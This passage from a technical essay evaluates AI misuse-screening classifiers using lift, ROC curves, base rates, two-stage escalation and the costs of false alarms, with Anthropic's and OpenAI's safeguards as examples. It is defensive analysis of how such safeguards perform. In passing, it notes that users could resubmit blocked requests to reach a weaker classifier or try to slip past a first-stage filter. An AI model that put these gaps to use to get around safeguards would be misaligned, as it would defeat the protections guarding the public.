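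If one classifier's ROC curve is on or above another's everywhere, its lift is at least as high at every flagged share and every base rate. A plot of precision against recall works for the same check, because Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves* that one curve dominates another in that plot exactly when it does so in a ROC plot.

*The Bane of Skew*, by Lampert and Gançarski, gives an example of two real detectors whose ranking changes with the base rate, though it uses a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises all thresholds. The detectors look for fissures in an aerial image. With 6.7% of the pixels showing a fissure, the detector that uses a Gaussian filter scores 0.361 and its rival 0.338. When precision is recalculated for a base rate of 50%, the Gaussian detector still scores higher, by 0.826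 to 0.777, but at 1% its rival does, by 0.131 to 0.109. The ranking changes at a base rate of about 3.3%.

That example uses one image, and its changes in base rate are calculated, not observed. But the cause is the same as for A and B, since the detectors' order by area can change only if their curves cross. Lampert and Gançarski also prove that two detectors with the same recall keep their order by precision at every base rate. If a service adjusted its thresholds to keep recall constant, the order by lift would therefore never change, but the service would have no control over how much it flagged.

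Provost and Fawcett combine the available classifiers instead of choosing one. Their hybrid follows the outer boundary of all the ROC curves, and they prove that for any K it selects K cases at least as well as any classifier it contains. Where the boundary runs straight from one classifier's curve to another's, the hybrid makes a weighted random choice between those two classifiers for each item.

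At a base rate of 1%, the hybrid of A and B uses A at its 0.1% false positive rate for about 74% of requests, chosen at random, and B at its 1% rate for the rest. It flags 1% of traffic and has a lift of 66.6, compared with 61.6 for A alone and 61.3 for B alone. But random assignment could be a problem in a safeguard that blocks requests, because a user could resubmit a blocked request and hope that it goes to the other classifier.

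### The case for lift when capacity is limited

Shmueli argues that the right measure depends on what people do with the scores. A spam filter decides about each message as it arrives, so it matters whether each decision is right. An emergency department eventually treats everybody, so the whole order of the queue matters. An employer with time for ten interviews cares only about who makes the top ten. Shmueli recommends lift for this last kind of problem.

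The area under a ROC curve (AUC), the curve's usual summary, does depend on the order below the cut. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. To show how AUC can mislead, Shmueli takes the list of 24 records from the worked example and swaps the labels at ranks 6 and 8, and those at ranks 12 and 16. This raises AUC from 0.938 to 0.951. But the top seven records now include a negative, which lowers lift there from 2.00 to 1.71, so someone with time to review only seven records should prefer the original ranking despite its lower AUC.

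A budget can impose the same kind of limit. Provost and Fawcett (2013), in *Data Science for Business*, describe a firm with 100,000 customers and $40,000 to spend on offers that cost $5 each. With unlimited funds, the most profitable plan uses one classifier and targets half of the customers. The budget covers only 8% of them, and a different classifier is the most profitable at that share.

Some AI screening flags a fixed share of traffic, as when a team reads the highest-scoring conversations each day. A filter that blocks requests as they arrive needs a threshold set in advance, because it has to decide before it has seen the rest of the day's traffic. But if its operators keep adjusting that threshold to hold the share of blocked requests steady, it behaves like a fixed-share system over the longer run.

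*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) draws a similar distinction between independent decisions and a fixed quota of K. Its survey of three machine-learning conferences found a consistent preference for measures designed for fixed thresholds or for the top K, although in many deployments decisions are independent and the right threshold is uncertain. Shmueli has nearly the opposite complaint. A 2019 search of the ACM Digital Library, an archive of computing papers, found 98 papers that used gains or lift charts and 57,310 that used other measures of classifiers. Both complaints could be justified, since lift is only one way to measure performance in the top K.

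### Does lift improve as harmful requests become rarer?

Shmueli used data from a Portuguese bank to test the effect of the base rate. The bank had phoned customers to offer them a term deposit, and 11.7% of the 45,211 records were positive, meaning that the customer had accepted. Shmueli trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 70% of the records and used it to score the rest. Shmueli then drew 50 samples of 5,000 scored records at each of three base rates: 5%, 11.7% and 20%.

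In the left part of the lift chart, where the share flagged is small, lift was highest in the samples with 5% positives and lowest in those with 20%. The differences shrank and eventually disappeared as the share grew. Shmueli concludes that, for any classifier better than random, lift at a small share is higher when positives are rarer.

This is correct as long as "better than random" means that the ROC curve is above the diagonal around the cut. The cut then moves up the curve as the base rate falls, so recall can't fall, and neither can lift, which is recall divided by d. This holds for both large and small flagged shares, although lift has less room to rise when a service flags half of its traffic.

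Shmueli's argument relies on AUC, which isn't quite enough. Suppose a classifier gives its highest scores to 2% of the benign requests, perhaps questions from biosecurity researchers, and ranks every harmful request above the other 98%. Its AUC is 0.98. But if the service flags the top 1% of all requests, the lift is zero at every base rate up to 50%, because every flagged request is benign.

Some of the rise in the bank experiment comes from the ceiling on lift. When a very small share is flagged, lift can be at most 5 if 20% of records are positive and at most 20 if 5% are, so even a perfect classifier would show a large difference. Shmueli also goes too far in calling the higher lift better performance. When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, A's lift rises from 61.6 to 65.0, but its precision falls from 61.6% to 0.65%.

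If a service flags a fixed share d of its traffic, precision can't exceed π/d, which is 1% when one request in 10,000 is harmful and the service flags one in 100. To get precision above 1%, the service would have to flag less than 1% of this traffic. Designers of hospital alarms have to both limit the number of alarms and meet a minimum precision, and *Partial VOROS* (2025) evaluates alarm systems only in the part of the ROC plot that satisfies both constraints.

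Shmueli also claims that the higher a classifier's lift at the original base rate, the more its lift will improve when positives become rarer. If this were true, the classifier with the highest lift on a test set would extend its lead in deployment. Shmueli suggests using the expected improvement as another criterion for choosing a model. The bank experiment can't test the claim, because it involved only one classifier.

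The claim is true at fixed thresholds, where the gap in lift between two classifiers widens as harm becomes rarer, but it can fail when a fixed share of traffic is flagged. Classifier A has a higher lift than B at a base rate of 1%. When the base rate falls to one in 10,000, A's lift rises by only 3.4 while B's rises by 23.4, so B overtakes A. A developer who relied on the claim would choose A and catch 650 of the 1,000 harmful requests, instead of the 847 that B would catch.

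The claim fails because lift at one share and one base rate describes a single point on the ROC curve, while the improvement depends on how steeply the curve rises beyond that point. The claim can fail even if the curves don't cross. A classifier could catch 90% of harmful requests with almost no false alarms, then catch no more until far down its list. At a 1% share, its lift is 90 whether one request in 100 is harmful or one in 10,000. This classifier beats A and B throughout, but its lift doesn't improve as harmful requests become rarer.

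### ROC curve or lift curve?

Provost and Fawcett's textbook advises care with lift curves when the proportion of positives in the test data may differ from that in the population. It recommends ROC curves when class proportions or costs are uncertain or unstable. In its example of online advertising, perhaps one viewer in ten million responds, so modellers often discard most of the non-responders to keep the data set manageable. This doesn't change the ROC curve, but it makes the numbers on the lift curve invalid. The textbook suggests that the lift curve's basic shape may still be informative.

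Shmueli disagrees and recommends lift for problems with limited capacity, even when the class proportions are unknown or likely to change. An analyst can draw samples with different proportions, as in the bank experiment, and look at the lift curve for each. Shmueli adds that lift at a new base rate has no theoretical derivation.

For any assumed base rate, the recall and false positive rate at each point on the ROC curve determine both the share of traffic flagged and the lift. Repeating the calculation for every threshold gives the whole lift curve. Here are the results for classifier B at two base rates.

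| False positive rate | Recall | Share flagged at π = 10% | Lift at π = 10% | Share flagged at π = 0.01% | Lift at π = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10% | 1.00% | 9.99 | 0.0020% | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 25% | 2.51% | 9.96 | 0.0125% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5.09% | 9.82 | 0.105% | 476 |
| 1% | 85% | 9.40% | 9.04 | 1.01% | 84.3 |
| 10% | 97% | 18.7% | 5.19 | 10.0% | 9.69 |

When 10% of requests are harmful, flagging about 1% of traffic requires the strictest threshold in the table. When only 0.01% are harmful, it requires a threshold with a false positive rate a thousand times higher. The shape of the lift curve is also a poor guide because it changes with the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, the curve is nearly flat until the service flags more than 5% of traffic, but at 0.01% it falls steeply from the start.

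A developer should therefore publish what Provost and Fawcett recommend, while a team with limited capacity should look at what Shmueli recommends. The ROC curve with a range of plausible base rates provides what both the developer and the team need. It also works when harmful requests are so rare that most samples of 5,000 would contain none.

A developer can sometimes rule out a change in which classifier is best without knowing the base rate. In the textbook's data on phone customers, about 7% leave their provider. A decision tree has the highest lift up to roughly the top 25% of customers, and a simple Bayesian classifier is better beyond that. Even if the tree had found every departing customer by that point, its false positive rate would be (0.25 − 0.07)/0.93, or 19%. The Bayesian classifier therefore can't overtake the tree at a false positive rate below 19%, and a company that contacts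 15% of its customers should prefer the tree however rare departures become.

The conversion is valid only if the ROC curve stays the same. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, think that assumption is reasonable for an infection that spreads without mutating, since more people fall ill but their symptoms stay the same.

It also requires recall, which is hard to measure if nobody knows how many positives there are. Vuk and Curk give this as a reason to use a chart of true positives against the share flagged, because an agency that doesn't know how many potential customers exist can still count the ones it finds. Two AI classifiers can be compared this way. If both flag the top 1% of the same traffic, the ratio of their lifts equals the ratio of the number of harmful requests reviewers find in each flagged set. If reviewers find 650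 in A's set and 847 in B's, B's lift is 1.30 times A's, whatever the base rate is.

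## What happens when the share flagged must shrink with the base rate?

The best classifier can change again as harmful requests become rarer, and the ranking of classifiers may never settle. The false positive rate levels off if the share flagged is fixed, but keeps falling if the share shrinks with the base rate. The best choice then depends on how the classifiers perform at stricter and stricter thresholds.

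### Why the share shrinks

A review team may not grow with the traffic. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its reviewers can read 2,000. The service then grows to 10 million requests a day, but harmful requests stay at 1,000 because nearly all the new users are ordinary office workers. The base rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the share the team can read falls from 2% to 0.02%. That share is still twice the base rate, so precision, which equals π·TPR/d, is still half of recall.

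A minimum precision has a similar effect. Reviewers may stop paying attention if only one flagged request in a thousand is harmful, and a company that suspends accounts may want at least half of its suspensions to be justified. Since precision can't exceed π/d, a service that needs a precision of q can flag at most π/q of its traffic. If q is 10%, the limit is 0.1% of traffic when one request in 10,000 is harmful, and 0.001% when one in a million is.

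### The likelihood ratio that a precision target requires

At a precision of q, the odds that a flagged request is harmful are q/(1 − q). Dividing them by the odds before flagging, π/(1 − π), gives the minimum likelihood ratio that a classifier needs:

LR = q(1 − π) / ((1 − q)π)

| Base rate (π) | LR for 10% precision | LR for 50% precision | Highest FPR for 50% precision, if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
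| 0.1% | 111 | 999 | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 1,111 | 9,999 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001% | 111,111 | 999,999 | 0.00005% |

The last figure allows one false alarm for every two million benign requests. The classifier from the first worked case, with an LR of 900, falls just short of 10% precision when one request in 10,000 is harmful. The stricter version of the Jev guardrail, with a measured LR of 230, would reach 10% at a base rate of one in 1,000 but would need an LR nearly five times as high at one in 10,000.

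Classifiers that operate at exactly the target precision all have the same lift, q/π, so lift can't rank them, but they differ in recall. The next table compares classifiers A and B from the previous section when each has to reach 10% precision. A is better at strict thresholds and B at looser ones.

| Base rate | LR required | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 71% | 95% |
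| 0.1% | 111 | 63% | 71% |
| 0.01% | 1,111 | 57% | 30% |
| 0.001% | 11,111 | 52% | Target out of reach |
| 0.0001% | 111,111 | Target out of reach | Target out of reach |

B fails first because its LR is never above 10,000, even at its strictest threshold. A's is never above 50,000.

### A overtakes B again

When one request in 10,000 was harmful and the service flagged 1% of its traffic, B had the higher lift, 84.7 against A's 65.0. If the service can flag only 0.02% of the same traffic, A's lift is about 2,760 and B's is about 1,350. In 10 million requests, A catches 552 of the 1,000 harmful ones and B catches 270.

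Here are the lifts when the share flagged is always twice the base rate, as for the review team above.

| Base rate | Share flagged | Lift of A | Lift of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 301 | 259 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 2,760 | 1,350 |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 25,100 | 5,740 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 47,600 | 9,900 |

Here A is the better choice when harmful requests are rare. If the share flagged is c times the base rate, and the ROC curves cross at false positive rate f and recall t, the classifiers tie at

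π = f / (c − t + f)

The ROC curves of A and B cross at a false positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 61.7%, so with c = 2 they tie at a base rate of 0.29%, or one in 347.

A may not keep its lead either. Suppose classifier C recognises only exact copies of known harmful texts, so it catches 20% of harmful requests with practically no false alarms. At a base rate of one in 100,000, its lift is 10,000, well below A's. At one in a million, its lift is 100,000, more than twice A's. Some other classifier might overtake C at an even lower base rate. We can't tell from a test that measures false positive rates down to 0.01% which classifier is best at 0.0001%.

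The same problem affects summary scores. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUC unreliable at low false positive rates, and recall at a single false positive rate too noisy. They instead use the area under the curve with false positive rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. This is a sensible compromise, but it would favour the wrong classifier for a team that can read only 0.02% of traffic. On that scale, A's average recall is 65% and B's is 75%. On a logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 0.1%, A's average is 54% and B's is 24%.

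### Classifiers that only answer yes or no

All of this assumes that the service can raise its threshold. A classifier that returns only "harmful" or "benign" has no threshold, so unless the service can rank the flags some other way, it can only act on fewer of them by discarding some at random. This lowers recall and the false positive rate in the same proportion, so the lift doesn't change.

Suppose the classifier from the first worked case answers only yes or no. It flags 0.109% of traffic with a lift of 826, compared with 551 for A and 460 for B at the same share. To get down to 0.02%, the service must discard about 82% of the flags at random, because the classifier doesn't rank them. Lift stays at 826, but recall drops from 90% to 16.5%, and both A and B are now better. A classifier with scores has the same problem when the service must flag fewer requests than its strictest usable threshold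 allows, for example if thousands of requests tie for the top score.

### Screening in two stages

Many services use two stages to flag only a very small share of traffic. The first stage uses little compute, scores all the traffic, and escalates the suspicious part to a more accurate second stage, which makes the final decision. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't block anything.

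Call the first stage's precision π₁. It is also the base rate that the second stage faces. The first stage's lift is π₁/π, and the second stage's lift, measured on escalated traffic, is the final precision divided by π₁. When we multiply the two, π₁ cancels:

(π₁/π) × (final precision/π₁) = final precision/π

The total lift is therefore exactly the product of the two stages' lifts, even if both stages tend to make mistakes on the same requests. In Anthropic's search of its internal transcripts, a second stage that cut the 9.2 million flagged transcripts to 400 without losing an incident would have a lift of 23,000. With the first stage's lift of about 52, the total would be about 1.2 million.

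One way escalation makes the second stage's task easier is by raising the share of harmful requests in the traffic it receives. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million requests are harmful, and the first stage escalates 950 of them along with 5% of the benign ones. The second stage then receives 500,900 requests, of which one in 527 is harmful. For a final precision of 50%, the second stage needs a likelihood ratio of 526 on this traffic, instead of the 9,999 that a single classifier would need on all traffic.

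The benign requests that reach the second stage are those the first stage flagged. Suppose a developer is choosing between classifiers X and Y for the second stage. Each catches 90% of harmful requests, including 855 of the 950 that reach the second stage. Across all traffic, Y raises twice as many false alarms as X, but mostly on requests the first stage has already filtered out. X raises false alarms on the same benign requests as the first stage.

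| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on all traffic | 9,999 | 19,998 |
| Lift when used alone | 826 | 431 |
| False alarms left after the first stage | 9,999 | 2,000 |
| Lift on escalated traffic | 41.5 | 158 |
| Total lift | 788 | 2,995 |

X is the better classifier on its own, but the only effect of adding the first stage to it is to lose a few harmful requests. If the stages made their mistakes independently, 5% of each classifier's false alarms would remain and X would keep its lead. The developer can't find out which case applies by testing X and Y on ordinary traffic, and so should choose the second stage by testing both on escalated traffic.

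There is some evidence that differences like this matter in real safeguards. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a two-stage system was sometimes slightly better than its second stage alone, even though that stage was their strongest classifier. They think this happened because the two stages made uncorrelated errors, so the first removed many more would-be false positives than would-be true positives. They used a fixed test set, and they warn that the result may not hold against people trying to get past the first stage.

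The type of first stage also affects which requests reach the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's two-tier filter starts with a fast classifier that checks whether content is related to biology. Anthropic's first stage checks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A second stage that follows a topic filter has to separate harmful biology requests from ordinary ones, so a developer should test it on biology requests.

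The second stage can't recover harmful requests that the first stage misses, so the first stage needs high recall when flagging a fairly large share of traffic. The classifier that does this best may be a poor choice for the final decision. If the first stage escalates 5% of traffic at a base rate of one in 10,000, B catches 90% of harmful requests and A only 69%. B would be the better first stage, even though A is better when a single classifier must flag just 0.02% of traffic.

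Using two stages also saves compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the compute per request as the compute for the first stage plus f times the compute for the second, where f is the fraction of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. They ignore harmful requests because they assume these are a negligible part of real traffic. This is safe at low base rates, since even escalating every harmful request would add almost no compute.

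### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, is a two-stage system with unusually detailed public figures. It guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. It checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the second classifier.

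Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In this shadow deployment, the system scored traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The lift in each case can be at most 1/d, where d is the share of traffic escalated or flagged.

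| | Share flagged | Ceiling on lift |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, on all traffic | 5.5% | 18 |
| Second stage, on escalated traffic | 0.91% | 110 |
| Whole system | 0.05% | 2,000 |

Here the second stage includes the probe's contribution to the final score. The lifts would reach their ceilings only if each stage caught every harmful exchange it saw. If the first stage caught 95% of them and the second caught 90% of those, the lifts would be 17.3 and 99, which multiply to about 1,710. The 95% and 90% are invented, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges there were.

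The system replaced three earlier designs. Exchange classifiers, used in the second and third, read the model's answer together with the request.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Production traffic refused | Ceiling on lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 1,370 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2,630 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 2,780 |
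| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 2,000 |

The cost formula reproduces the savings quite well. In the third system, the first stage used about a third as much computing as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was about 0.43 of what running the second stage on everything would use. The probe uses almost no computing and escalates 5.5%, which lowers the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the third system's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same reduction. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the final system at about 1%.

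The final system flags more traffic than the one before it, so its ceiling on lift is lower. Its actual lift could still be higher if it catches more of the harmful requests. The systems also guarded different models, so some of the differences in refusals may come from the traffic.

The developers set the earlier systems' thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so that the first two systems refused 0.1% of it and the third system's second stage, used alone, flagged 0.1%. In production, the three systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. A share chosen on one body of traffic evidently doesn't carry over exactly to another, although part of the third system's drop comes from its first stage, which can only remove flags.

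Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the final 0.05% with 0.38% from the first generation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* as the increase in refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, while the newer figure counts queries over a month. Comparing 0.05% with 0.073%, the newer paper's figure for its own version of the old design, seems fairer, and it puts the improvement at about a third instead of nearly nine-tenths.

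### What a flag rate leaves open

A flag rate of 0.05% limits the false positive rate to about 0.05%, because there can't be more false alarms than flags. It doesn't measure true prevalence, precision or recall. A system that flagged one exchange in 2,000 at random would have the same flag rate and a lift of 1.

| True prevalence | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall | Highest possible lift |
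|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 20% | 100% | 2,000 |
| 0.001% | 2% | 100% | 2,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.2% | 100% | 2,000 |

If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the system would have to miss at least half of the harmful exchanges. If one in a million were harmful, at least 499 of every 500 flags would be false alarms. The second case seems more likely for weapons of mass destruction, given how little misuse Anthropic found among its contractors, but the flag rate is compatible with both.

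Developers can also raise the flag rate on purpose. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers have what it calls a "safety margin", mostly harmless requests that it blocks to be more confident of catching the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5's safeguards trigger in up to 5% of sessions. Comparing this figure with 0.05% tells us little, because the two have different units and cover different kinds of harm.

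Precision also depends on what counts as harmful. Anthropic intends the cybersecurity classifiers to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. A blocked request from one of these professionals is a true positive if "harmful" covers everything Anthropic intends to block, but a false positive if it covers only malicious requests. The same flags would have much higher precision under the first definition.

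A lower flag rate can come from a better classifier rather than a stricter threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier with more detailed rules about benign uses, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. If recall stayed the same, lift rose by a factor of about 6.7 (1/0.15). Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research requests but published no recall figure, so the actual change in lift is unknown.

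*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more informative figure. It describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation just after it responds. On Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Dividing 78% by 1% gives a likelihood ratio of 78. If the stronger classifier flagged one conversation in 10,000, lift would be about 77, and the stronger classifier would flag fewer than 1% of the conversations that self-assessment flags.

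These numbers would suit a first stage, and the method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It also produces a priority score, so a team with less time can review the most urgent conversations instead of a random sample. But the 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, not recall of true harm. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. If the stronger classifier was one of those methods, such discoveries would be false alarms according to its labels.

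## Is the classifier with the highest lift the one to deploy?

The classifier with the highest lift is not necessarily the one to deploy. Lift measures how concentrated harm is among the flagged requests, but it doesn't measure how much harm the classifier misses. If two classifiers flag the same share of traffic, the one with the higher lift also catches more harmful requests and is the better choice. If they flag different shares, the choice depends on how the benefit of catching a harmful request compares with the damage done by a false alarm.

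Suppose a classifier flags only three of 10 million requests, and all three are exact copies of a known attack. If 1,000 of the requests are harmful, the classifier's lift is 10,000, the highest possible, but it misses 997 of the harmful requests.

### The value of a catch and the cost of a false alarm

Let V be the value of catching a harmful request and C the cost of a false alarm. The expected value of screening, per request, is

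π·TPR·V − (1 − π)·FPR·C

The average value per request screened equals the share flagged times the average value of a flag, which is precision·V − (1 − precision)·C. At a given base rate, lift determines the average value of a flag but not the share flagged.

The next table compares classifier A at its strictest threshold with classifier B at a false positive rate of 1%. The counts are for 10 million requests.

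| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 0.001% | 1% |
| Lift at one in 10,000 | 8,330 | 84.3 |
| Caught, of 1,000 harmful requests | 500 | 850 |
| False alarms | 100 | 99,990 |
| Lift at one in a million | 47,600 | 85.0 |
| Caught, of 10 harmful requests (average) | 5 | 8.5 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100,000 |

At one in 10,000, B catches 350 more harmful requests than A and raises 99,890 more false alarms, or about 285 for each extra catch. B is therefore better only if a catch is worth more than 285 false alarms. In general, the classifier with the higher recall is better if

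V/C > (1 − π)(FPR_B − FPR_A) / (π(TPR_B − TPR_A))

At a base rate of one in a million, V/C has to exceed about 28,500 for B to be the better choice. A has the higher lift at every base rate, because its likelihood ratio is 50,000 and B's is 85. But if a catch is worth 1,000 false alarms (V/C = 1,000), B is the better choice at one in 10,000, but not at one in a million.

When harm is rare, the comparison depends almost entirely on π multiplied by V/C. If harmful requests become ten times rarer, each catch has to be worth ten times as much to justify the same choice. B also has to be better than no screening, which requires V/C above 118 when one request in 10,000 is harmful.

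These calculations are valid only if V and C are measured from the same baseline, which here is no screening. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that this is easy to get wrong. A published table of costs for bank loans assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would not, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. The equivalent mistake in AI screening would be to count V as a gain for each catch and also as a loss for each miss. That counts the same harm twice and would lower the break-even ratio in the example from 285 to 143.

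### If the thresholds can move

So far A and B have each had one threshold. If the service can use any threshold on either curve, the best choice at V/C = 1,000 changes like this:

| Base rate | Best choice | False positive rate | Recall | Its lift | Highest lift available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | B | 10% | 97% | 8.9 | 99.8 |
| 0.1% | B | 10% | 97% | 9.6 | 980 |
| 0.01% | B | 1% | 85% | 84.3 | 8,330 |
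| 0.001% | A | 0.01% | 55% | 5,210 | 33,300 |
| 0.0001% | A | 0.001% | 50% | 47,600 | 47,600 |

A always has the highest lift at its strictest threshold, but that setting is the best choice only in the last row. The best choice switches from B to A at a base rate of about one in 28,000.

Sometimes the best policy is to flag everything, which has a lift of 1. With these classifiers and costs, this is true once more than about 2.9% of requests are harmful. OpenAI announced a restriction of this kind in October 2026. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and it won't reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons, whatever the reason for asking. Among people who ask such questions, this policy has perfect recall and a lift of 1. It makes sense if honest users lose little from a vaguer answer.

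### Who decides what a false alarm costs?

V and C both depend on what happens after a flag. A wrongly refused user may only have to rephrase a question, while a wrong report to the police could put someone in jail. V is the harm that the action prevents, so it is lower for a refusal if the user can find the same information elsewhere.

In this notation, Elkan's rule for the best decision is to act when the probability of harm is above C/(V + C). Here is the rule applied to three actions, with invented values in units of one wrongly refused request.

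| Action | V | C | Minimum probability of harm | Minimum LR at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 5 |
| Send to a human reviewer | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% | 40 |
| Report to the authorities | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 9,999 |

On average, B's flags at a 1% false positive rate would justify a refusal or a review but would be far from justifying a report. Flags at A's strictest threshold would justify all three. A service may therefore need different classifiers, or at least different thresholds, for different actions.

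V can also vary between requests that trigger the same action. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment, and $20 if it annoys an honest customer by refusing a payment. On Elkan's figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above 2%. A developer could similarly set a lower threshold for bioweapons than for minor fraud.

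The company that runs the model makes most of these decisions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. OpenAI investigates only some cases in depth, and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It also has milder options. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

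From July to September 2026, OpenAI reported users to law enforcement more than 200 times. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not give the number of users or conversations behind this figure, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without that information, nobody outside the company can estimate the precision or lift of its referrals. Even a very high lift would not show how many dangerous users the company missed.

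In one case that OpenAI cites, police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but if the accusation is false, it led police to jail an innocent man.

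People who see the same evidence can also disagree about whether to act. The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed a user's conversations about gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" and only banned the account. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect until after the police had released the user's name. Governments can evidently influence the threshold too. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI has since promised to keep analysing how it assesses imminent and credible risk, and at ministers' request it will set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

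A company pays for its reviewers and loses some of the customers it annoys, but other people bear most of the harm from a missed attack or a mistaken arrest. A company that chooses V and C alone could therefore set both too low for the most serious actions. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that medical classifiers should reflect human feedback about how bad different errors are relative to each other, instead of a fixed standard. Something similar seems reasonable for AI screening, although potential victims of an attack are harder to consult than patients in a clinic.

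### Why F1 can reverse the order

Developers who don't want to choose V and C often use a summary score instead. One of the most common is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* shows that the F1 ranking of two classifiers can reverse when only the base rate changes. The ranking of A and B reverses in this way at the two fixed thresholds in the first table.

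| Base rate | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.914 |
| 10% | 0.667 | 0.876 |
| 1% | 0.666 | 0.599 |
| 0.1% | 0.662 | 0.144 |
| 0.01% | 0.625 | 0.017 |

Precision can't reverse their order like this, because it ranks them by likelihood ratio, which stays the same at fixed thresholds. F1 also includes recall, as a formula from Williams makes clear:

F1 = 2·TPR / (TPR + 1 + FPR·(1 − π)/π)

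When harm is common, the last term in the denominator is tiny, so F1 depends almost entirely on recall and B scores higher. As harm becomes rarer, that term grows until it outweighs the others, and F1 then ranks classifiers by likelihood ratio, as lift does. A and B have the same F1 at a base rate of about 1.4%.

F1 isn't enough to choose between classifiers without knowing how many false alarms a catch is worth. At a base rate of one in 10,000, A's F1 is 37 times B's, but B is still better if a catch is worth more than 285 false alarms.

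Ranking classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve can also give the opposite order when the base rate changes, as it did for Lampert and Gançarski's two fissure detectors. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* plots another example, at base rates of 10% and 0.1%. If we calculate the area for A and B at those rates, B leads by 0.91 to 0.75 at 10%, but A leads by 0.57 to 0.37 at 0.1%. As harm becomes rarer, precision collapses first at the looser thresholds, where B is strong, so the stricter thresholds account for more of the area.

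Calculating the area at the true base rate doesn't guarantee the right choice either. At a base rate of 0.1%, A has the larger area, but a service that flags 1% of its traffic gets a lift of 81.9 from B and 64.6 from A. B is also the best choice when catching one harmful request is worth 1,000 false alarms.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that this dependence on the base rate is generally undesirable for comparing models. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* removes it by calculating F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve at a fixed reference base rate. That makes scores from different test sets comparable, but the choice of reference rate can change which classifier scores highest. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* warns that researchers could pick the rate that most favors their own classifier, and recommends plotting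 the score against the base rate. Such a plot is better than a single number, but a plot of expected value would be more useful to anyone who can estimate V/C even roughly.

### Correcting probability scores for a new base rate

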